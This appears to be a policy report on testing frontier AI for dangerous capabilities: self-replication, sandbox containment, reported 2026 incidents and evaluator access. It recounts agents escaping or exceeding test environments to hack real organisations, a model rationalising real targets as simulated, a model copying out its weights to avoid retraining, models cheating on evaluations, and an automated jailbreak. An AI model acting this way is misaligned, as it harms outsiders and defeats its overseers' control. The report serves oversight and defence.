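Elicitation matters here, as it does in other capability tests. When a willing agent in Air's experiment failed after handing over to its second agent, the usual cause was running out of working memory or a file transfer timing out, not a lack of ability. Air and colleagues also did not tailor the software to the downloadable models, so a determined attacker would probably get better results.

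A replication test is easier to grade than a biological attack plan, because a program can check whether a copy is running and answering questions. Writing the test doesn't require state secrets, and a deliberately flawed practice server is much less dangerous than instructions for altering a virus.

In a replication test, the hazard is a running agent that testers have asked to break into computers and copy itself. To make the test more realistic, they have to give the agent more tools and network access. A written biology test, by contrast, is hazardous mainly because of the information in its questions and answers, which people can lock away.

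In their main experiments, Air and colleagues put the agent and its target on an isolated network. In some successful runs, however, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from its own machine, without anyone suggesting it. The download was harmless, but it showed that the agent could reach the internet. In the demonstration on three continents, the machines had public internet addresses, and the last copy could still attack further targets when the researchers ended the experiment.

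For replication tests, a secure place to run the agent is often scarcer than expertise. Even large developers have had trouble providing one, as became clear in 2026 when agents went beyond their test limits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) presents containing models in sandboxes as the company's protection during the research stage. An ordinary company that uses someone else's model has even less reason to attempt an end-to-end replication test, because it lacks a secure facility and the model's developer can measure the ability better.

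### How much priority should ARA get?

Large developers have made ARA less prominent in their safety policies over time. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company made it a "checkpoint" that didn't automatically require them, and in 2026 it removed replication from that set of thresholds.

OpenAI made a similar change in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company deals with dangerous capabilities. ARA had been part of a broader category called Model Autonomy, and OpenAI made it a "research" category, for which the company promises to study the threat and develop better tests. By contrast, for a "tracked" category, such as cybersecurity, OpenAI tests every major new model and must have adequate safeguards before it releases one that crosses a threshold.

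OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Tests must be able to measure the capability, and at least one credible threat must be that severe. The harm must also be new, meaning people couldn't cause it with existing tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI says it doesn't track autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) because the threat models for it aren't mature enough yet, but that ARA could qualify later.

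There is a good case for this decision. Nobody has described in much detail how a self-copying model would then kill thousands of people, and a threshold that isn't based on a clear threat would be arbitrary. UK AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication. The most capable models also need specialised hardware, which limits where a copy could run undetected.

OpenAI's definition of ARA also excludes harm that depends on abilities the company already tracks. A model that spread by hacking, as in Air's experiment, would mostly fall under the cybersecurity category, which does affect releases. The gap left by the "research" label is therefore smaller than it seems. It would mainly affect a model that spread without hacking, for example by earning money and paying for its own computers.

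The case for tracking ARA depends more on what happens if the judgement is wrong. A developer can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice, but Air and colleagues point out that no single off switch can stop a population of agents running on many people's machines. If loss of control is visible only afterwards, developers can't wait for a clear example before testing for it routinely. Scores have also risen quickly on both UK AISI's components and Air's easy target.

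An agent also wouldn't need a motive of its own, because a criminal or a hostile state could release one on purpose. Every model that copied itself in Air's experiment is free to download, and the smaller ones run on hardware that costs one or two dollars an hour to rent. The lack of spontaneous attempts is no reassurance about deliberate release, and only partial reassurance that models won't copy themselves unprompted. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

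OpenAI assesses the wider risk of loss of control under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines it partly as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. But that is a much broader commitment than a promise to test for replication before each release.

Other developers' plans also lack detail. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the published policies of 12 companies and found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". Most companies described open research questions instead of specific protections. The review covers only written commitments, and some companies may do more in practice.

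OpenAI may yet change its position. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and the announcement still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

On balance, the threat models are too immature to support a precise threshold, but that is a weak reason to leave ARA out of routine testing. Component tests take few resources to repeat once built, and developers already have most of the necessary staff. Developers could run the tests on every major model and agree in advance that certain results would delay a release until they had investigated. A clear example would be a model making working copies of itself on well-defended machines, which would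 justify a delay even without a complete theory of the eventual harm.

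## What makes a test setting controlled, and what did the failures of 2026 show?

A test setting is controlled if nothing in the test can harm people outside it. Testers have to contain the agent's actions, the model itself and any hazardous information that the test uses or produces. Containing one of these does not contain the others. An agent can attack a stranger's website while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and an employee can leak a set of dangerous questions without running a model. Laboratory trials also have biological materials to contain, which is a job for biosafety reviewers.

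### Containing the agent

Testers usually put an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated so that the agent's actions can't affect outside systems. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a setup in which a model's tools, such as one for running code, operate inside the sandbox. The model itself can be elsewhere, so the sandbox doesn't stop a person from stealing the weights.

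A sandbox for a dangerous test needs several measures:

- Network isolation blocks connections to anything outside the test. If the agent needs outside software, the tester can copy it in beforehand or allow connections to a short list of addresses.
- Short-lived credentials are passwords and keys that expire quickly and that staff can revoke. They limit the damage if an agent uses one in a way the testers didn't intend.
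- Live monitoring means that a person or a program watches the run as it happens and can block an action outside the agreed scope. Logs that staff read afterwards can only establish what went wrong.
- A tested shutdown is a rehearsed procedure for stopping the agents and cutting off their machines. Without a rehearsal, staff may discover during an emergency that the procedure misses a machine.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. The guidance recommends using short-lived credentials, testing the shutdown procedure and working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access.

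Sandboxes vary greatly in strength. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a column by the head of the software vendor Coder, describes a draft scale from 0 to 4 for rating each layer of a sandbox. At level 1, the software inside can ignore the restriction. At level 2, the software can't bypass the restriction, but an operator could change the settings, perhaps by mistake. At level 3, the core of the operating system enforces the restriction and nobody can undo it during the run. By this standard, a prompt telling an agent to stay off the internet provides almost no containment.

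### Containing the model and its dangerous versions

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it indefinitely and train away its refusals. Developers therefore restrict who can reach the weights and watch for large transfers of data. But a person with a login to a model running without safeguards can misuse it without stealing the weights. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that a malicious employee could use such a model to plan a large cyberattack, and that outsiders might gain access if a company's security is weak.

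The main protection is an access list that records who may use which version of a model, for what purpose and until when. Someone has to remove names as well as add them. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, found that outside evaluators may keep access they no longer need because the field has no standard procedure for revoking it. RUSI considers permission to change a model's internals especially dangerous because an intruder could use it to alter the model's behaviour unnoticed.

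### Containing hazardous information

Biology question sets and answer keys can help an attacker, just as nuclear ones can. Test transcripts may be worse, because a model running without safeguards can give a detailed answer that isn't in the questions or the answer key. Testers need to treat all three as hazardous. They can store them away from ordinary work files, give each person only the parts they need and send outside graders as little as possible.

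Limits on publication are harder to set because secrecy also hides mistakes, as it does in classified tests. UK AISI keeps its methods confidential and restricts the publication of sensitive results, according to *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. A less restrictive option is to publish the method, the scores and a few harmless sample questions, and share the rest privately with governments and other developers. A tester that has to remove something from a report can at least state whether the missing part affects the conclusions.

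Deciding how long to keep transcripts is also hard. Deleting them promptly reduces the hazard, but investigators may need them months later. The investigations of 2026 relied heavily on old transcripts.

### The incidents of 2026

The most serious case began at OpenAI in July, during a cyber test of models without their usual guardrails. The company had meant the test environment to be isolated, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe an attack that lasted several days. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, on behalf of METR and with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were in contact with one another between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

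Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* (2026) reports that the company found no changes to the public models and datasets it hosts.

UK AISI had its own incident later that month. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking.

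Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a total of 44 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

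Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during cyber tests. It found these cases by reviewing about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The models had run without their cyber safeguards, in tests built by an outside partner. They had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but the partner's test setting was connected to the internet by mistake. At least two of the organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and in one case harmful code from a test ran on real machines.

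The review missed a fourth case, from January, because Anthropic hadn't realised that some other transcripts also came from tests with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

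Another incident, on 29 July, occurred in a test run by the security firm Irregular. The test environment was supposed to be closed, but a misconfiguration let OpenAI's models reach the public internet, where they exploited a real website that they treated as part of the exercise. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* reported that Irregular had told OpenAI of related incidents involving other developers in the same environment. Irregular later found that a single fault in one test scenario had caused the incidents its customers disclosed publicly, according to SC Media. A mistake by one contractor can therefore affect several developers.

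In September, an internal OpenAI research model briefly reached the internet through another misconfiguration. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Meta, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed unwanted behaviour by agents, according to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026).

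These cases can't be combined into a failure rate because the tests were too different. UK AISI's agents overstepped in about one run in 12 on a single hard challenge with an open connection. Anthropic's first review found about one incident per 47,000 transcripts across a wide variety of tests. Still, Anthropic's figure shows that a faulty setting can produce tens of thousands of uneventful runs before anyone is harmed.

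### Broken, misconfigured or open by design

OpenAI's sandbox at the time of the Hugging Face attack failed because it had a flaw the company didn't know about. At Irregular, the barrier that everyone was relying on wasn't there. At UK AISI, no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems, but harm could have come through a connection that the institute had chosen to provide.

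Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. A developer whose agents break out needs a stronger sandbox and a second barrier behind it. Staff can catch a misconfiguration by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before every set of runs, a check that takes minutes. UK AISI needed a better way of deciding when an agent should have internet access, so neither measure would have helped it.

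The distinction also affects what can be inferred about the models from each incident. Getting out of a closed environment is evidence of hacking ability but using an open connection is not, though what an agent does with that connection may be evidence of how it tends to behave. The models in Anthropic's four cases had been told that everything around them was simulated, which partly excuses their behaviour. UK AISI's agents had not been told to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge within its intended scope. But some agents went outside that scope even when they had the information they needed to solve the challenge within it.

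TechRadar's columnist thinks the OpenAI incident mainly shows that the sandbox was poor, and that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome. He may be right about OpenAI, although his company has a commercial interest in the argument. But the argument doesn't explain UK AISI's case, in which the sandbox held.

### How the testers responded

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes before it resumed them:

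1. Tighter control of internet access. Staff now have to justify a connection for each test, where previously the cyber tests had one as standard.
2. Monitoring of each test as it runs, with the ability to flag or block actions outside its scope. In July, the institute had relied on general security monitoring, which raised the alarm only after the agents had acted.
3. A review of how it designs tests, including checks that the agent can solve each task by the intended route. Designers must also assume that a capable model may go beyond its instructions.

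Several of its teams worked on these changes with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on cybersecurity. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing. It described this as the first phase of the work. OpenAI resumed training its frontier models the same day, with internet access blocked.

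UK AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published on 23 October, its researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation and started the model partway through, with a summary of what it had done so far. They then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would cause harm. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people.

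The researchers also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express, this didn't reduce the rate of attacks. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the person was simulated. It never gave a faulty argument that a target was real, so all its errors let it continue.

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) the same day. When Anthropic restarted the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026). Training evidently makes a large difference, but UK AISI found similar problems in other companies' models.

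These results are a strong reason not to rely on a model's judgement to keep a test safe. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real was the most obvious correction, but it didn't work. UK AISI concluded in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The Australian guidance likewise warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It is for tests in which agents can run code or use networks and credentials, or in which testers have reduced a model's safeguards, so it would have applied to all the cyber tests that went wrong in July.

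### Realism and containment

UK AISI had a good reason to connect its agents to the internet. A real attacker can look things up and download tools, so a model tested without internet access may seem less capable than it is. But an open connection can also involve outsiders in the experiment without their consent.

The usual compromise is a cyber range, a simulated network that testers let an agent attack. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), Ghanem explains that the institute used to adapt public hacking puzzles, which were too simple and rarely included defenders watching the network. Its own ranges have several operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive software. Such ranges take a lot of work, however, and the work on Zero Energy took months.

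Testers can simulate parts of the web too. *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how Google tests an agent that browses the web in Chrome. The agent types a site's real address, but the sandbox intercepts the request and sends back a page from one of thousands of imitation websites. An obviously fake address would make the agent more likely to suspect a test. Every run starts from a clean copy, so an agent's actions can't affect the next run. Google built this for ordinary tasks such as finding a podcast. A dangerous-capability test would need much more, such as imitation software projects with people who answer messages.

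A simulation can reveal dangerous behaviour without putting outsiders at risk. In UK AISI's simulated security job, 29.2% of GPT-6 Astra's runs included a successful supply-chain attack on targets outside its scope, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was only 6.3%. The same kind of behaviour had caused the worst of the July incidents. A company deciding how much freedom to give Astra could learn from this result without waiting for an attack on a real project.

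Astra may have recognised the simulation, as UK AISI acknowledged, and attacked because it knew that nobody would be hurt. The institute's later work on Mythos 5 weakens this objection, because that model also decided that real people were simulated. If a model excuses its behaviour in real situations as "only a test", the same excuse in a simulation is a warning sign. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The percentages still do not predict how often Astra would attack in real use.

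A more serious limitation is that designers can simulate only what they have thought of. UK AISI had never seen an agent target real people in this way before July, and it published the Astra test two months later. The experiment on the open internet therefore revealed a behaviour that a simulation might have missed. That doesn't justify repeating it on strangers, but a system can pass a simulated test and still pose dangers nobody has yet imagined.

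Keeping an agent from learning about its surroundings is also difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI reported on an agent it had sandboxed on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified UK AISI by name, from which an agent can guess that it is being tested. It also inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

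Diario TI describes a sensible proposal to test agents in stages. They would start on simulated networks with artificial targets, then move to monitored environments with decoy data and permitted destinations. They would reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of allowed addresses and human approval for risky actions. Some capabilities would still be uncertain, such as whether an agent could fool a real bank, and testers should report that uncertainty.

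### Is a well-funded tester controlled by default?

The incidents of 2026 show that testing dangerous models at a large developer or a government institute is not automatically safe, even though these organisations employ security engineers and have strong reasons to avoid a scandal. The incidents happened at two of the leading developers, a specialist security firm and a government institute whose job is to test such models.

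These organisations already knew about the danger. In March, UK AISI had published a way to measure whether agents can escape from sandboxes, and on 7 July it described using frontier models to search its own platform for misconfigurations. On 21 July, four days before the first of the unsanctioned actions, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

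The developers run far more tests than anyone else, so they will have more incidents even if they are more careful. They also found and disclosed many of these cases themselves. A small company might never have noticed, as at least two of the victims in Anthropic's incidents didn't. The incidents are therefore no reason to move dangerous tests to less experienced organisations. UK AISI needed two months, several teams and help from the government's cybersecurity experts to make its changes, and few companies could match that.

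Money and expertise make control possible, but testers still need evidence for each test that the setting is closed. SC Media's columnist suggests that every evaluation should leave a "receipt" that records the software version, the configuration, who approved it and what had changed since the last test. If a fault came to light months later, the tester could then work out which runs it affected. Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of transcripts partly because it had been wrong about which tests had internet access.

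A developer's assurance that it has fixed the problem isn't enough either. On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training with tighter security, METR and Redwood Research reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

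## Which institutions provide experts, model access and facilities?

Testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon requires people who understand such weapons, a version of the model that won't refuse, and a secure place to run the test. Hardly any organisation has all three, so specialist testing relies on agreements between governments, developers and private evaluators. In Britain and the United States, these agreements are voluntary.

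### Where the experts work

UK AISI has roughly 100 employees, who come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The New York Times described them in May 2026 as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. In one session, four of its experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. This kind of test requires both skill with AI, to get past the refusal, and knowledge of anthrax, to judge whether the recipe would work.

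The institute can't match what AI companies pay. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages for what some call a "tour of duty" in government. Because these stints are temporary, the institute has to keep recruiting. To avoid a conflict of interest, its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. The conflict is harder to remove when a junior tester hopes to work for a developer later.

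The American centre, CAISI, can draw on specialists from elsewhere in government. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that evaluators from several agencies can take part in its tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. This makes particular sense for nuclear questions, because the Energy Department's national laboratories employ the people who design the country's nuclear weapons. But the specialists' own agencies may need them when CAISI has a model to test.

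CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also runs a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. NIST relaunched it in 2026 with six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the agency has published no record of the consortium's meetings or achievements since it began in 2024. This makes it hard to tell whether the new group will supply usable expertise.

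Among private organisations, SecureBio specialises in biology, while METR and Apollo Research focus on what models can do, or might try to do, on their own. Developers rely on the same few groups. SecureBio helped write the virology questions that Meta used, and it is now reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's latest risk report. If its experts misjudged which missing laboratory skills hold attackers back, the same mistake could affect both companies.

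Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, is promoting a bill that would require government reviews of AI systems. He argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace these reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He is clearly right about nuclear weapons, but his argument is weaker for biology, where experts without clearances have written the best-known tests.

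### Agreements to test unreleased models

Five developers have agreements with CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Government evaluators can test models before and after release. By May 2026, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

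The May agreements built on the earlier partnerships, which the centre and the developers had renegotiated to fit directives from the Commerce Secretary and the White House's AI plan. A later administration could revise the agreements again, or a developer could decline to renew. Meta, which also trains large models, was not among the five developers.

UK AISI's access also depends on developers' consent. In April 2026, it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers don't receive information about how the leading models are trained, so they can't easily check whether a high score comes from training on similar questions.

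The European Union has stronger powers. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise to give independent evaluators sufficient access to their models, including versions without safeguards where appropriate.

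It is unclear how much CBRN testing the AI Office could do with its own staff. Its Safety Unit contributed to a series of articles on evaluation methods, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, but a biological test also needs virologists. For the classified part of a nuclear test, the office would probably have to ask France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons. The AI Office has legal power that UK AISI and CAISSI lack, but it hasn't shown comparable expertise.

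### How much access, and at what risk?

Greater access allows a more thorough test, but it also means that more can be stolen or carelessly leaked. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the defence think tank RUSI, matches kinds of access with the security risks they create. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and uses three levels of access that Charnock and colleagues had proposed. The table gives a simplified version, with some of the main risks and controls at each level.

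| Level | What the evaluator gets | Main risks | Matching controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | The model's answers to prompts, and basic documentation | Jailbreaks; training a copy of the model on its answers | Limits on queries, session logs, and agreed rules for reporting jailbreaks |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words, and the ability to fine-tune | Tampering with the model or removing its safeguards | Fine-tuning inside a sandbox, with access that expires |
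| AL3 (white-box) | The weights, architecture, training data and internal documents | Theft of the weights, or of the knowledge needed to rebuild the model | A secure computing environment from which nobody can export data, and security screening of staff |

The risk also depends on the kind of access an evaluator has within a level. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind. Hurel and colleagues rate its risk as high for tampering, jailbreaks, harmful use, and access that continues after it should have ended. They rate the risk of letting an evaluator send prompts as high only for jailbreaks.

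They also rate test results and other evaluation data high for accidental exposure, because these can reveal a model's known weaknesses. An evaluator who never handles the weights may therefore still hold information an attacker wants.

These ratings are expert judgements, not counts of past incidents, and many of the report's examples don't involve evaluators. The clearest relevant case is from 2023, when Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model and the model's weights appeared on a public file-sharing network. Meta hadn't adequately restricted what the researchers could do with the files. A secure environment that let them use the weights without downloading them would have made the leak much harder.

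Hurel and colleagues assign developers responsibility for the technical controls, such as passwords that expire automatically, and assign developers and evaluators joint responsibility for most procedures and all contract terms. They also recommend a term requiring evaluators to tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours. For a CBRN capability, the contract should probably also let evaluators tell the government, since otherwise the developer decides who else hears about it.

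Google supported the project, which considered only private evaluators and models whose weights aren't public. The access levels also don't account for whether the model's safeguards are on, although someone with only black-box access can misuse a model whose safeguards are off. A developer should therefore base its controls on what the model will do for a user, as well as how much of its internals the user can see.

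### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

Before then, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can cause harm while its developer is still using it internally. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't examine by sending prompts. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it has since become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

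#### Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears architectural details could leak because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

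Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require METR to remove information in certain narrow categories, but METR can object publicly without revealing what it removed. These terms are better than the earlier negotiations suggested. Reuters had reported that same week that Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about trade secrets and wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

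Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture.

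Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. OpenAI says they can use some of the same internal resources as its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. These include partly trained models, source code, training data and conversations with staff. Goodfire, which specialises in analysing how models work internally, will study training runs.

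Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice. It will check four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developer.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

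Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction on what employees say could be a serious limitation, because a worried employee may be the only source for a problem that nobody wrote down.

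The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. This criticism seems right, because OpenAI gives each evaluator what it needs for a particular assessment, whereas METR's team at Anthropic has broad access with a few exceptions. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which is plausible. If the four months run from the signing, Apollo will finish in March 2027 at the earliest.

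So far, these arrangements add little to CBRN testing. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) and safeguards during training and internal use. SecureBio is the only evaluator known to be working on chemical and biological weapons risks at either company, but it has the least access and can't publish without permission. METR could still help indirectly if its broad access lets it discover that Anthropic has run its CBRN tests badly or ignored the results.

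### Facilities and money

Embedded evaluators use the developer's own computers, so the weights never leave the company and the evaluators avoid much of the cost of secure testing, such as building a protected data centre. But the company being tested then controls the test equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's hardware is operationally independent only in a loose sense.

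Technical methods might eventually reduce this dependence. In March 2026, the American centre began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. In principle, an evaluator could then test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. That would be especially useful for biology questions, which evaluators need to keep private.

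Developers also pay for much of the most expensive specialist testing. Amazon ran the attack-plan study, which needed 67 experts, and the Frontier Model Forum helped fund the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Governments could fund trials that no company wants, for instance because the result might delay a release.

The British government spends far more on its AI institute than the American government spends on its equivalent, CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which would make the British budget about $80 million a year. The New York Times reports that UK AISI has £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing and that CAISI would receive about $10 million in 2026. Those two figures are not directly comparable, because the British one is a total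 for an unstated period and the American one is for a single year. At $80 million a year, the $480 million would last about six years.

That annual budget, about £60 million, pays for much more than salaries. If all 100 staff earned £145,000, their pay would total £14.5 million, about a quarter of the budget. The rest is presumably available for costs such as computing power, test environments and outside research. CAISSI's whole budget, about £7.5 million, would cover only about half of those salaries.

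### UK AISI and CAISSI compared

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Research into the most serious risks, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and manipulation of people | Tests for national security risks, including hidden flaws in foreign rivals' models; the government's main contact with industry on testing |
| Power over developers | None | None |
| Staff | About 100 | A small team with an acting director, plus experts from other agencies |
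| Money | £360 million in total; about $80 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Output | Tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025; publishes research but keeps much of it private | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026; no longer publishes its research |

The numbers of tests aren't directly comparable, because CAISI might count several evaluations of one model separately. Britain's clearest advantage is stability. According to ABC News, one director of the American centre lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

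The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. By August, members of Congress were asking why, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) had reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding. Such a law would make it harder for an administration to close or reshape the centre, but wouldn't by itself make developers cooperate.

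In October, CNA relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

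Cairncross then left the government, and President Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him, according to Tulsa Today's *National Cyber Director Selected* (2026). It is unclear whether she will take over his role at CAISSI. The administration appears not to have appointed a permanent director for the centre by early December 2026.

Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right. But the centre currently publishes nothing, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has interfered with its findings. Resuming publication would do more to answer the critics than any change in who its staff report to.

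### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began under another name in November 2024. Its members are institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the members had renamed the network and that Britain had become its coordinator.

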